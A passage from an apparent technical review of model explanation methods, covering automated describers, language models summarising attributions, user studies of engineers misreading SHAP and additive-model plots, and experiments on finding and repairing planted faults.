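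UNBOX cannot easily describe features that are hard to put into words, such as the texture of the leaves behind a howler monkey. It is also slow, taking about 15 seconds per round on two high-end graphics processors, so 1,000 rounds for a single class take more than four hours. And it finds only what makes a class most probable, not how the probability changes as the input changes, which a maintainer would want to know about a forecast.

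*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) tested how far to trust automated describers, using more than 2,000 functions whose true behaviour the researchers knew. Some functions work on numbers and others on text, and some behave differently in a small region of their inputs. One, for example, returns a country's capital unless the country is in Asia. Each describer is a language model that chooses inputs, runs the function on them and writes a description. The best describer, based on GPT-4, failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately.

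In one failed case, the function drops from 9.7 to 0.7 as its input passes 5.7. GPT-4 ran it on every whole number from −50 to 50 and received 8.05 at 5, 3.81 at 6 and 1.23 at 7. It then wrote that the drop lay between −6 and 0. The experiment was good, but an engineer who read only GPT-4's report of it would look in the wrong place.

Other failures occurred because the language models tried too narrow a range of inputs. They tended to start with common words such as "apple" and "dog", which reveal nothing about a function that responds only to spiders. When the researchers supplied a few starting examples, GPT-4's score on functions that respond to a particular topic rose from 0.56 to 0.89.

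A describer can also easily miss a small region where a function behaves unusually, and an average score can hide the omission. For numerical functions, the describer also writes code, which passes if its average squared error is less than 10% of the average squared output. Suppose a function returns the absolute value of its input, except between −5 and 5, where it returns 64. Code that ignores the exception passes, with an error of only 2.6% over the tested range. The spike at zero degrees in the smaller building's model is the same kind of exception. Schwettmann and colleagues therefore ask for such regions separately, and found that language models can miss them.

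Working out a system's behaviour from outside is still hard for models newer than GPT-4. In *ChiProgramBench* (2026), AI agents try to rebuild a hidden electronic circuit by setting its inputs and reading its outputs. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded fully in 21 of 54 trials and GPT-6 Astra in 20, typically after about five hours of work. These circuits are probably harder than most of the FIND functions, so the success rates aren't comparable.

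### Checking a description by prediction

A description of a real model has no answer key to compare it with. The usual test is whether a reader, human or machine, can use it to predict the model's outputs on new inputs. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives the score as a difference:

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

In some tests, the reader predicts the model's output on a new input. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes others in which the reader sees one input with its output and explanation, then predicts what the model will do when that input is changed. The second kind is closer to what a maintainer does when planning for a sensor fault.

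The choice of test inputs matters because a high average score can hide a fault, as it can with a surrogate. If the building model's forecasts are wrong only on hot evenings with few people, and these make up 2% of hours, a reader could predict 98% of its outputs from a description that never mentions those hours. The test should therefore include extra questions from unusual regions. For functions with an exception, FIND draws two of the ten test questions from the exceptional region.

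A test can also be too easy. In FIND, a language model reads the description and picks which of three input-output pairs fits it. GPT-4's descriptions of text functions scored 0.82 on this test, but the code it wrote for the same functions reproduced the outputs exactly in only 23% of cases. A vague description is often enough to rule out two alternatives picked at random.

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that when the reader is a language model, it can predict answers without using the explanation. Such a reader knows that offices use more power on hot afternoons, and could predict many of the building's forecasts from that alone. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) tests the reader with and without the explanation, and instructs it to predict the explained model's answer instead of the correct one. Adding questions where the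 explained model's answer differs from common sense would make the test even stricter.

Researchers can compute an exact answer key for small artificial settings. In *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, Gross and Spieker (2026) studied language models of the kind people use to explain the choices of automated decision-makers. They built seven settings, including a slippery grid, a stock market and a job-scheduling problem. A model checker, software that examines every state a system can reach, calculated the exact probability of success after each action. The researchers asked the language models questions such as which action was best, how likely success was, and whether a group of states contained a dead end.

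Qwen3.5 passed 85% of the tests and Gemma 4 31B passed 70%. The small Gemma 3 1B scored 43%, below the 51% for random answers. Qwen3.5 scored 0.99 on the puzzle of ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river, but 0.59 on job scheduling, where random answers scored 0.53. The river puzzle is famous, so the model may have learned the solution in training. Spotting a dead end among several states was the hardest type of question on average, which is discouraging for engineers who want a language model to point out rare failures.

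These questions were about the setting and the best possible actions, not about what a particular decision-maker does. Gross and Spieker argue that a language model can't faithfully explain any decision-maker's choices if it gets such facts wrong. A model that gets the facts right could still explain the choices badly.

### Training a model to describe itself

If the deployed model is a language model, an engineer can ask it how it behaves. Without special training, the answers are poor. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025), language models classified financial records and stated which way each input had pushed the result. Gemma-2-9B's statements agreed with the SHAP values 50% of the time, and 57% when it also had to give reasons. The paper suggests that the models were guessing each input's effect from its name.

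Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to train this ability in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. In one experiment, they added a line such as "Hint: B" to multiple-choice questions. A copy of the model had to say whether the original's answer would change without the hint, and what the new answer would be. They knew the right response because they had also run the original without the hint.

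| Model giving the explanation | Fully correct |
|---|---|
| Trained copy of the target model, Qwen3-8B | 83.4% |
| A different model, Llama-3.1-8B, with the same training | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B without the training | 8.9% |

The untrained model predicted a change only 8.6% of the time, although about half the answers changed. Training clearly helps, and the gap between the first two rows suggests a model has some advantage in describing itself.

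An engineer can answer this question directly, though, by deleting the hint and running the model again, which takes seconds. A trained explainer would be more useful for questions that take thousands of runs to answer. Even then, Li and colleagues say that people should always check such descriptions with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

### When a fluent answer is wrong

The most serious objection to explanations in words is that a wrong one reads as well as a right one. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) describes a language model that wrote a paragraph about the attributions it received for one loan applicant. The model wrote that the applicant's age, income and reason for borrowing all raised the risk, when the attributions showed that all three lowered it.

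The language models tested in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) copied at least 90% of the input values correctly on every dataset, but sometimes reversed an input's effect. In 86% of these reversals, they presented something in the applicant's favour as a reason for the refusal. For instance, having no checking account sounds bad, but it counted in the applicant's favour in the credit model.

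This error is particularly harmful to a maintainer because it replaces the model's surprising behaviour with what everyone expects. A language model summarising the pneumonia model might write that asthma raises the risk of death, and the doctors would not notice the mistake.

One way to prevent a language model from misreporting results is to keep it away from them. TalkToModel uses a language model to translate the question but writes its answers from templates, so the language model can't report an effect in the wrong direction. Another way is to check the text afterwards. The system in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) extracts the rank, direction and value that a text gives for each input, compares them with the SHAP table and sends back corrections. The extraction also relies on a language model, but ordinary code could do the comparison, which is safer than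 asking a language model whether the text looks right.

Users may not be careful enough to catch these errors. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) found that people understood an AI system better and trusted it more with a conversational interface than with a dashboard. But users of both relied on the system too much, and conversations powered by language models made this worse.

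### Missing numbers and faulty sources

Descriptions in words also tend to leave out quantities. "The forecast rises with outdoor temperature" is true of versions P, Q and R of the building model, so an engineer can't tell from it which version is running. A description can include numbers, though, and it need not leave out much. In *NEURON* (2026), a clinical system, the written explanations mentioned inputs that accounted for 94% of the total SHAP attribution. But that figure counts even vaguely mentioned inputs as covered, and the remaining 6% could include an input that matters only in rare cases.

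A well-written answer will still mislead if it is based on misleading data. Suppose a query tool for the building stores conditional SHAP values, which split the temperature effect equally between the sensors in all three versions of the model. An engineer who asks whether the model relies on sensor B will be told that it accounts for half of the effect, even if the running version is P, which ignores that sensor.

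The best reply is to answer questions by running the model wherever possible. A tool like TalkToModel, which can change inputs and run the model, would raise sensor B alone and report how much the forecast changes. GLARE's database can't support this kind of test, because it holds only explanations of past images.

The engineer still has to think to ask about sensor B. TalkToModel can search for patterns in a model's errors when the user has no specific suspicion, but only among recorded cases. One pattern it reported for the diabetes model was a group of only two patients, on which the model was wrong 100% of the time.

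## Do engineers read these explanations correctly?

An accurate explanation can still mislead an engineer who misreads it. Supporters of additive models and effect curves usually expect trained readers to interpret them correctly, since a curve is only a line chart. In *Gamut*, Hohman, Head and colleagues (2019) chose additive models for a study of data scientists partly because reading one takes only average skill with maths and graphs. Others worry that a tidy plot makes engineers feel they understand the model, so they stop checking.

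The main evidence comes from Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*. They watched 11 data scientists use explanation tools on a model with known problems, then surveyed 197 more people.

### Six planted problems

Kaur and colleagues interviewed six data scientists about the problems they faced at work, then built six such problems into an exercise. The exercise used a model that predicted whether a person in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000. The researchers changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the mean, to imitate software that fills in missing values with an average.

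The researchers gave each of the 11 participants the data, the trained model, a printed tutorial and one explanation tool picked at random. Six had an additive model from the InterpretML package, and five had SHAP plots of a boosted-tree model. After exploring freely, the participants answered ten questions, six of them about the planted problems.

| Problem | How it appeared in the exercise | Participants who noticed |
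|---|---|---|
| Changes over time | A model trained on 1994 data, proposed for use today | 10 of 11 |
| Too little evidence for debugging | A request to improve the model from 20 misclassified people | 8 of 11 |
| Badly filled gaps | A spike at age 38 | 4 of 11 |
| Redundant inputs | Education recorded twice, in two forms | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Weekly hours grouped as 0–30, 30–60, 60–90 and 90+ | 3 of 11 |
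| Duplicate categories | "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" | 1 of 11 |

Kaur and colleagues report an average of 2.5 problems per person, although the counts in the table average 2.6. They scored generously, giving credit for any mention of confusion, suspicion or a need for more testing.

Even so, the average overstates how well the participants read plots. An engineer can doubt a model trained on 1994 data, or a repair based on 20 people, without studying any curve, and those two problems account for 18 of the 29 times participants noticed a problem. The other four problems concerned the plots of individual inputs, and participants noticed them in only 11 of 44 cases. Yet they rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7, and their confidence that the explanations were reasonable at 5.0.

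One participant saw the spike at age 38 in the additive model and wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense". The participant read the curve correctly, because the model did favour 38-year-olds, but mistakenly treated the model's behaviour as a fact about people.

Another participant ran a statistical test on the ages, found that it agreed with SHAP and concluded "All's good!" But the test used the same altered data as the model, so it was bound to agree. An engineer could make the same mistake by checking the spike at zero degrees in the smaller building's model against the logs. The logs would show high demand whenever the reading was zero, because they contain the same false zeros.

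Some participants trusted the tools because they were popular. One reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". Two others more or less gave up on their tool because it did not explain enough.

### Scrambled explanations

The survey used the same data, models and tools, but respondents saw finished plots and could not explore the data themselves. About half saw the normal plots. For the other half, the researchers rearranged the input names in the rankings and in the explanations of single predictions, so that the least important inputs appeared most important.

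Four multiple-choice questions tested whether people could read the plots, for instance by naming the third most important input. People with the additive model answered more accurately than people with SHAP, felt more confident in their understanding and found the task less demanding. This was true of both the normal and the scrambled plots.

Scrambling lowered people's confidence that the model was reasonable, so they were paying some attention to the content. But it did not significantly change their confidence in the explanations or their willingness to deploy the model, and few people in any group wrote down a suspicion. 18.3% rated the model low for deployment and 14.2% were neutral, so about two thirds thought it was ready. However, the rating had no consequences for them, and some relied on the model's good accuracy figures instead of the plots.

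The two tools explained different models, which makes the advantage of additive models over SHAP less clear. The models' accuracy was almost the same (0.907 for the additive model and 0.904 for the boosted trees), but boosted trees can contain interactions, which scatter the dots in a SHAP dependence plot. So the SHAP group may have had a harder model to read as well as a different plot. Nori and Caruana, who co-wrote the study, also work on additive models, although the team registered its comparisons in advance.

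The researchers also asked respondents to explain what the axes meant. Every plot had one axis showing a score, and the table shows how well respondents described it. "Title only" means they repeated the axis title.

| Plot | Accurate | Partly accurate | Title only | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prediction | 5.6% | 16.4% | 23.4% | 54.6% |
| Curve for one input | 1.9% | 7.5% | 43.0% | 47.6% |
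| Ranking of all inputs | 1.9% | 1.9% | 48.2% | 48.0% |

This test is strict, since someone can see that a curve rises without being able to define its units. Kaur and colleagues acknowledge that they struggled to separate a general grasp of the plots from a deeper understanding of the scores. But many people mistook the score for the model's prediction, which could lead to errors. In a yes-or-no model like this one, contributions are in log-odds, so a contribution of +1 raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but one of 5% only to about 12.5%.

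People who had used machine learning for longer, or used it more in their daily work, read the plots more accurately. Those with more experience and those who read more accurately also gave lower ratings for deployment. But one respondent with two months' experience worried about the spike in the late thirties, and another with four years' experience saw no warning signs in a scrambled explanation.

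### Exploring the curves on screen

The respondents to this survey had only static plots. Hohman and colleagues built an interactive tool, Gamut, after asking nine machine learning researchers and practitioners what they would want to know about a model. Gamut shows an additive model's shape functions next to a breakdown of a single prediction. A user can point to a different value on a curve and see how the prediction would change.

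Twelve data scientists each used the tool for about 90 minutes, on models of outcomes such as house prices and heart disease. They wrote down their own questions, then answered those and a set prepared by the researchers. All 12 were able to do this, though none had used the tool before and half had only a year's experience of machine learning. Some at first mistook the breakdown of one prediction for an explanation of the whole model. The less experienced participants tended to prefer explanations of single predictions, while the most experienced moved easily between these and the curves.

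This is the best evidence here that trained people can read curves. But the researchers planted no faults and had no comparison group with static plots. They also noticed that participants were "eager to rationalize explanations" before asking whether the explanations were right, much like the person who accepted the spike at 38.

### When a clear model hides a mistake

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether seeing inside a model helps people notice its errors. In four experiments, 3,800 members of the public estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Everyone who had a model saw the same forecasts for the same apartments. Some could also see the model's weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, and some saw a model with two inputs instead of eight.

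In the first experiment, each person guessed what price the model would predict for an apartment, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. People who could see the weights of the two-input model guessed its predictions best. But on ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than people who used an eight-input model with hidden weights. Following the model exactly would have made their estimates more accurate.

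The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model overpriced it because the two extra bathrooms added $700,000. People who could see the weights corrected this error less than people who couldn't. The table shows whether this also happened in the other experiments.

| Experiment | People | What was different | Effect of seeing the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
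| 1 | 1,250 | Original design | Smaller corrections |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to typical US levels | Smaller corrections |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own price before meeting the model | No significant difference |
| 4, without a warning | 397 | People did not guess the model's prediction | Smaller corrections |
| 4, with a warning | 403 | A message pointed out the unusual apartments | No significant difference |

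The researchers think the extra numbers distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. The fourth experiment fits this explanation, since people randomly assigned to see the warning made larger corrections. The third experiment is weaker evidence for having people predict first, because its participants were not randomly assigned to predict first or look first. When they made their final estimate, they also had their own earlier price on screen, whereas people in the first two experiments had their guess at the model's prediction.

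Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could see from the weights that the model overvalued bathrooms, and they used this to design the apartment that it would misprice. An engineer auditing a model in advance is in a similar position, while an on-call engineer judging one strange forecast is closer to the position of the study's participants.

Even a readable model gets harder to follow as it grows. In the first two experiments, participants were worst at predicting the outputs of the eight-input model with visible weights. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) found that its 1,000 participants were less accurate at predicting a model's output, and at saying how a small change to the inputs would affect it, when the task took more arithmetic operations.

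### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies suggest that interactions are particularly hard to read. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) compares two ways of showing how the hour of day affects a forecast of bicycle rentals. One draws a separate curve for each situation, such as working days and days off. The other draws a main curve plus heat maps for pairs of inputs, as an EBM with pairs does. Twenty-five people, from novices to experts, answered questions about both.

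| Question | People | Correct with separate curves | Correct with heat maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long until the forecast falls by 50 rentals? | All 25 | 40% | 12% |
| The other question | All 25 | 68% | 56% |
| Both together | All 25 | 54% | 34% |
| Both together | 13 advanced or expert | 65.4% | 30.8% |

These percentages imply only two scored questions per display, so the 13 experienced people gave 17 correct answers out of 26 with the curves and 8 out of 26 with the heat maps. The comparison also favours the curves, because participants practised on them first and the researchers did not vary the order. Even with that help, the experienced people got about a third of the answers wrong with the curves.

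The result for heat maps matters because Kaur and colleagues, in their 2020 study, tested an additive model whose functions each had one input. An engineer who adds functions of two inputs to gain accuracy can't assume the model is as easy to read as theirs.

*FINCH* (2025) reports similar trouble with another display of interactions. Its participants were very experienced in machine learning, and nearly all knew both SHAP and partial dependence. They all struggled with the part of the plot that showed interaction effects, and only three eventually felt they understood it.

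The largest recent study, *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025), tested mainly non-experts. It showed 818 people explanations of a model that recommended loans and favoured men, and asked them what the model would decide, which input mattered most and which inputs pushed the decision each way. Participants scored highest with LIME bar charts, at 41.2 points, and scored 39.7 and 38.7 with two kinds of SHAP plot. They scored 23.9 with curves showing how the output for one applicant would change with each input.

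The questions suited bar charts, which display each input's contribution, whereas readers of the curves had to work it out. A question about what would happen if the applicant were five years older would have favoured the curves. The low score therefore shows that curves communicate attributions poorly, but not that people can't use them for the questions they are meant to answer.

How well people thought they understood the model was only loosely related to their scores, with a correlation of 0.33. In the 2020 survey, confidence and accuracy correlated at 0.49. Confident readers are therefore somewhat more likely to be right, but their confidence is a poor substitute for testing their understanding.

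Satisfaction is also a poor substitute for correct reading, because someone who misreads a plot without realising it may still be satisfied. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) had ten novices and ten experts interpret partial dependence and SHAP, but its aims were to assess usability and satisfaction.

Explanations in words might avoid some of these problems. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), experts consulted about explanations under European data protection law found SHAP plots confusing, and one said written text was usually easier to understand. In the TalkToModel study, people looked up facts more accurately by asking in words than with a dashboard. But someone who reads "age 38 raises predicted income" can accept it as uncritically as the person who saw the spike.

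The 2020 findings therefore still look broadly right. Trained people misread explanations, especially of interactions, and their confidence only weakly predicts their understanding. But these newer studies did not repeat the most important test, in which working data scientists were given a model with planted faults and the researchers counted how many of the faults they noticed.

### Better plots and better habits

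Training might help engineers read these explanations correctly. More experienced respondents in the 2020 survey were more accurate, which supports this, but people who are good at reading plots may also be more likely to stay in the field. Most respondents could not explain the axes even with the printed tutorials. Practice with feedback might work better, using plots of models whose faults the teacher already knows.

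Improving the axes and labels takes less work. One of the 11 data scientists complained that different plots used different scales, while many of the others didn't notice and misjudged how much each input contributed. Kaufman and colleagues tested a related improvement, printing the values of the model's output and each input's contribution on the curves. Comprehension rose by 0.68 standard deviations, but people's perception of the model's bias rose by only 0.22. Clearer labels seem to help people read a plot more than notice a problem with the model.

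Interactive tools let an engineer follow up on a suspicion. Kaur and colleagues recommend such tools, and the data scientists who used Gamut could not imagine answering their questions without interactivity. But an engineer who thinks the spike at 38 makes sense sees no reason to investigate it.

Asking engineers to predict a curve before they see it might help them notice when it conflicts with their expectations. Before opening the temperature curve for the smaller building, an engineer could sketch the expected shape, such as a smooth dip in mild weather if the heating is electric. The spike at zero would then contradict the sketch. The sketch should be specific, because the Gamut participants also wrote down ideas about the model beforehand and still tended to rationalise what they saw.

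Software could also point out suspicious places, as the warning did for the unusual apartments. It might flag any value where a curve jumps and then immediately returns. But the researchers in the apartment experiment knew which cases were odd, whereas an automatic check would miss some faults and flag some harmless patterns.

### An experiment to settle the question

A decisive experiment would give working maintainers the same model and vary only the explanation:

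1. Train a boosted-tree model in which each tree uses a single input. Its shape functions and SHAP dependence plots then have the same shapes, which removes the main flaw in the 2020 comparison. Train a second model with a few interactions.
2. Plant faults like the spike at 38 in some of the inputs. In others, include patterns that look odd but are genuine, such as a jump in demand when the building opens. Otherwise, someone who distrusts every plot would get a perfect score.
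3. Assign engineers at random to shape functions, SHAP plots, written descriptions or no explanation. The last group can still inspect the data and run the model. In each of the other groups, have half the engineers sketch what they expect before they look.
4. Ask what the model will output for new inputs, which patterns are probably faults, and how sure the engineer is of each answer.

If each engineer judged one fault, the experiment would need about 150 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 25% to 40%. It would need fewer if each engineer judged several faults. The 2020 survey had about 50 people per group.

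If engineers with plots gave more accurate answers than those without, and were right about 90% of the time when they said they were 90% sure, the case for trusting a trained reader would be strong. If the plots raised confidence more than accuracy, the critics would be right. Engineers might also predict the outputs well but still accept the planted faults, in which case teams should spend less effort redesigning plots and more getting people to question what they see.

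## Do explanations help engineers find and repair faults?

An engineer can read a curve correctly and still miss the fault, or find the fault and not know how to fix it. For example, the smaller building's model treats a temperature of exactly zero as a hot afternoon. An engineer who already suspects a problem at zero can confirm it by checking the temperature curve there, but one who doesn't has to find the spike among all the other curves. To repair the fault, the engineer then has to change the data or the model so that forecasts improve on freezing mornings without getting worse on hot afternoons.

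Explanations seem to help engineers most in confirming faults they already suspect. Whether they help engineers discover new faults depends heavily on the type of explanation, and few studies have measured whether they help with repairs.

### Confirming a suspicion

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a network to tell birds from dogs, using pictures with every bird against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network then sorted empty scenes of sky and bamboo with 97% accuracy, so it had clearly learned the backgrounds. The link between background and animal is a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but has no real connection with it. Heatmaps from the attribution methods highlighted the background, so someone who suspected this fault could have confirmed it from a few pictures.

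The heatmaps were less useful for other faults. When the researchers gave 10% of the training pictures the wrong label, the heatmap for a mislabelled picture looked much like the heatmap from a network trained with the correct label. Some attribution methods also produced almost the same heatmap after the researchers replaced the weights in the network's upper layers with random numbers.

The researchers then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for an imaginary company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw pictures of dogs, the predicted breeds and the heatmaps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model for sale. Depending on the attribution method, the median rating was 3 or 4 for the sound model and 2 or 3 for the model that relied on backgrounds. Most testers said that model's heatmaps did not highlight what they expected, but some recommended the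 model anyway. The testers firmly rejected the models with other faults, mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong. A wrong forecast in kilowatts would be harder to spot than a wrong breed. All the testers saw heatmaps, so the study can't show how well they would have done without them.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in one class of training images. To check that a network relied on the tag, they added it to untagged images that the network had placed in other classes, and counted how many moved to the tagged class. They counted a network as defective if more than 85% moved, and as normal if fewer than 10% did. When the researchers knew what they had planted, the attribution methods could detect the tag and the stripes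 but did worse on the blur. The methods also sometimes wrongly suggested that a normal network relied on a planted signal.

The check with the added tag is an invariance test of the kind CheckList uses. It is more direct than reading a heatmap and less prone to false alarms. An explanation is more useful for confirming a suspicion when the engineer can't easily change the relevant part of the input, such as a background's texture.

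Letting people choose what to look at may also help. In *ASQ-IT*, Amitai, Amir and Avni (2024) gave 13 graduate students a simulated driver that began steering into other cars after a particular event. The students knew about the fault and had to find its trigger. They all watched the same two clips and wrote down their guesses. Eight could then request clips of particular situations, such as the car starting in lane 2, while the other five had a fixed set of 40 clips that an algorithm had picked as important.

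On a scale from 0 to 3, the average score of the eight students who could request clips rose from 1.0 to 1.9, and four gave the exact trigger as their final answer. The average for the five with fixed clips fell from 2.0 to 1.4. Three of these five rejected the correct answer in favour of a vaguer one, and only one gave the exact trigger at the end. The scoring exaggerates the fall, because students with the right answer among several guesses got 2 points at first but had to choose a single answer at the end. The groups are also very small. Still, the students with fixed clips said they had no way to look for evidence against their guesses, which fits the result.

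### Discovering a fault that nobody suspects

Adebayo and colleagues' 2022 study mainly considered engineers who don't know what to look for. In their example, an engineer receives a network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays but relies on a hospital's tag. If she looks at explanations for images without the tag, they may look much like those from a normal network. The researchers measured this similarity and concluded that none of the methods they tested could reliably reveal an unknown signal.

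Researchers ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. They told one group about possible spurious signals and did not tell the other. Participants judged dog-breed classifiers using heatmaps, a ranking of the most influential training pictures, or a test of how much the model relied on named concepts. A control group saw only the predictions. None of the explanations helped people who had not been told about the signals. Among people who had been told, only the concept test helped, and only when the signal was visible. Someone must name a concept before testing for it, so the test is useful for confirming suspicions.

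*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS): Some Post-Hoc Explanations May be Effective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlations*, a 2022 reply, proposes a way to score any explanation method on how well it can reveal a signal that the user does not know about. But even if an explanation contains the necessary information, an engineer may not notice it.

Software developers did little better with LIME and SHAP. Weber (2025) ran three online surveys for *Explainability for Embedding AI*. In the first, 96 people said how much they would want explanations from nine systems that use AI, such as navigation and predictive policing. Another 116 answered the same questions with five ordinary programs added, such as email. People with a technical background wanted fewer explanations than everyone else for the ordinary programs, but just as many for the AI systems.

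In the second survey, 17 computer science students and professionals saw worked examples of LIME and SHAP. They were about evenly split on whether the tools were helpful, and two thirds saw no benefit in using them to judge how far to trust a system. Half of the experienced developers saw at least some benefit in using them to find faults, and the other half were neutral. Less experienced participants were uncertain or sceptical.

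The third survey tested whether people could find two faults that Weber had planted in a dataset of Californian house prices. One fault replaced the median income in a quarter of the records where the house value was above 200,000. The other swapped the names of two inputs, longitude and the number of households, so that latitude looked very important and longitude looked unimportant. The 21 participants were 14 computer science students, three software developers, two data scientists and two academic researchers. Each used LIME and SHAP on both the original and the altered data.

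Two participants found one of the planted faults with SHAP, and one did so with LIME. Yet participants generally felt that they understood the model, found its explanations plausible and were confident in it. The sample was so small that the true success rate with SHAP could be anywhere from about 1% to 30%, and the study had no comparison group that searched without LIME or SHAP. Checking the range of each column would have exposed the swapped names, because longitudes in California are always negative and the number of households cannot be less than zero.

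In Weber's third survey and most of Adebayo and colleagues' tests, people judged a whole model from explanations of individual outputs, so the results are better evidence about heatmaps, LIME and SHAP than about global explanations. A global explanation, such as a single curve covering every record, would show a spike at zero, but someone looking at explanations of a few forecasts would see it only if one of those hours had a reading of zero.

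### Finding faults with tests and slices

Tools designed to find failures have better results. Ribeiro and colleagues asked people who build language software to look for faults with or without CheckList, one such tool. Those who used it wrote twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs. That is up to 50% more bugs per test, so the benefit didn't come only from writing more tests. In a separate trial, the team responsible for a commercial sentiment model found new bugs with CheckList, even though they had already tested the model extensively.

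These two studies are some of the best evidence that a method helps practitioners find faults, because one involved a commercial team working on its own model and the other had a comparison group. But neither study measured whether anyone repaired the faults.

*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people shown slices can correctly describe where a model fails. Fifteen participants looked at groups of photographs from an object detector's test data. Forty of the groups came from two slice-finding methods, Domino and PlaneSpot, and others were random samples of the detector's mistakes. For each group, participants described the kind of image on which they thought the detector did badly.

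The researchers checked 180 of these descriptions on other photographs. If someone wrote that the detector missed stop signs in snow, they collected up to 40 photographs of stop signs in snow and calculated

gap = accuracy on all stop signs − accuracy on stop signs in snow

A description counted as correct if the gap exceeded a chosen threshold, such as 20 percentage points. People were more likely to give correct descriptions with slices from Domino or PlaneSpot than with random mistakes, but were still sometimes wrong. Different people often described the same slice differently.

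A description that fitted most of the images in a slice was no more likely to be correct than one that fitted fewer. This makes sense because a slice contains many failures and may leave out similar images that the model handled well. For example, if it rained 80% of the time in the building's city, about 16 of the building's 20 worst forecasts would be for rainy hours even if rain had no effect on their accuracy. The engineer therefore has to check the forecasts for other rainy hours before collecting more data on rain.

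### Turning a finding into a repair

An explanation can guide a repair if an engineer can use it to tell the training software what to change. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, studied networks that predict a label from scores for readable concepts, such as "hooked beak" or "forest". Six people looked through the concepts and marked those that should have no bearing on the answer. The researchers' method, CBDebug, then repaired the network as follows:

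1. Remove the marked concepts, but use their scores to estimate how strongly each one appears in every training image.
2. Shuffle the labels in a copy of the data, which breaks the link between labels and backgrounds. Train a classifier to estimate the probability p that a given combination of label and background came from the shuffled copy.
3. Give each image a weight of p / (1 − p). A waterbird on a beach is common in the real data, so p might be 0.2 and the weight 0.25. A waterbird in a forest is rare, so p might be 0.8 and the weight 4.
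4. Mix pictures of the unwanted concepts, such as bamboo, into images with low weights, and retrain.

The table shows accuracy on the group where each network did worst, such as waterbirds on land. "Ordinary retraining" means removing the concepts and then retraining on the same data without weights.

| Network and images | Original | Concepts removed | Ordinary retraining | CBDebug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
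| PIP-Net, birds | 71.9% | 74.4% | 72.5% | 79.4% |
| PIP-Net, cats and dogs | 52.4% | 55.0% | 53.3% | 57.3% |
| Post-hoc CBM, birds | 25.8% | 13.9% | 33.2% | 51.9% |
| Post-hoc CBM, cats and dogs | 84.5% | 73.9% | 84.4% | 89.3% |

Removing the concepts helped one kind of network slightly but harmed the other, Post-hoc CBM, which had only 10 to 30 concepts and so probably had little left to rely on. The fault also often returned in a new form after ordinary retraining. For example, after users removed the background concepts from the bird classifier, it learned to use "water" and "bamboo" instead. An engineer who correctly identifies a fault and deletes the input responsible can therefore make the model worse, or see the fault return after retraining.

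CBDebug had the best result in every row, but the results varied a lot. For Post-hoc CBM on birds, the standard deviation across the six users was 16 percentage points. The researchers also chose datasets with known spurious correlations and asked the users to pick out spurious concepts, so the users did not have to discover that something was wrong.

A language model could do the users' job about as well. With its choices, worst-group accuracy for Post-hoc CBM reached 58.3% on birds and 87.5% on cats and dogs. Recognising that a forest is not part of a bird takes only common sense, but it took medical knowledge to recognise that asthma should not lower the risk of death. On photographs of faces, the same procedure raised worst-group accuracy from 8.7% to 51.3% but lowered average accuracy from 76.2% to 68.7%, so a maintainer would have to decide whether the repair was worth that loss.

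### Scoring an explanation by the repair

In *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) propose measuring directly how much explanations help with repair, using a coding agent (a language model that can read and run code) in place of the engineer. Their benchmark, EvalXRL, gives the agent a deliberately broken system and one explanation method, which it can use as often as its budget allows. The systems learn by trial and error to control equipment such as traffic lights or data-centre cooling. In one planned fault, a temperature sensor reads five degrees too high.

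The score compares performance P before and after the repair with that of a system that never had the fault:

score = (P_repaired − P_broken) / (P_sound − P_broken)

Suppose a fault raises the building model's average error from 10 to 30 kilowatts, and an agent given an explanation makes a repair that reduces it to 15. The repair removes 15 of the 20 extra kilowatts, so it scores 0.75. If the same agent reduces the error only to 20 without an explanation, it scores 0.5, and the explanation's contribution is 0.25. An explanation that directs the agent to the wrong sensor could raise the error to 34 kilowatts, for a score of −0.2. The main score counts negative values as 0, so the researchers will also report the original values to show when a method does harm.

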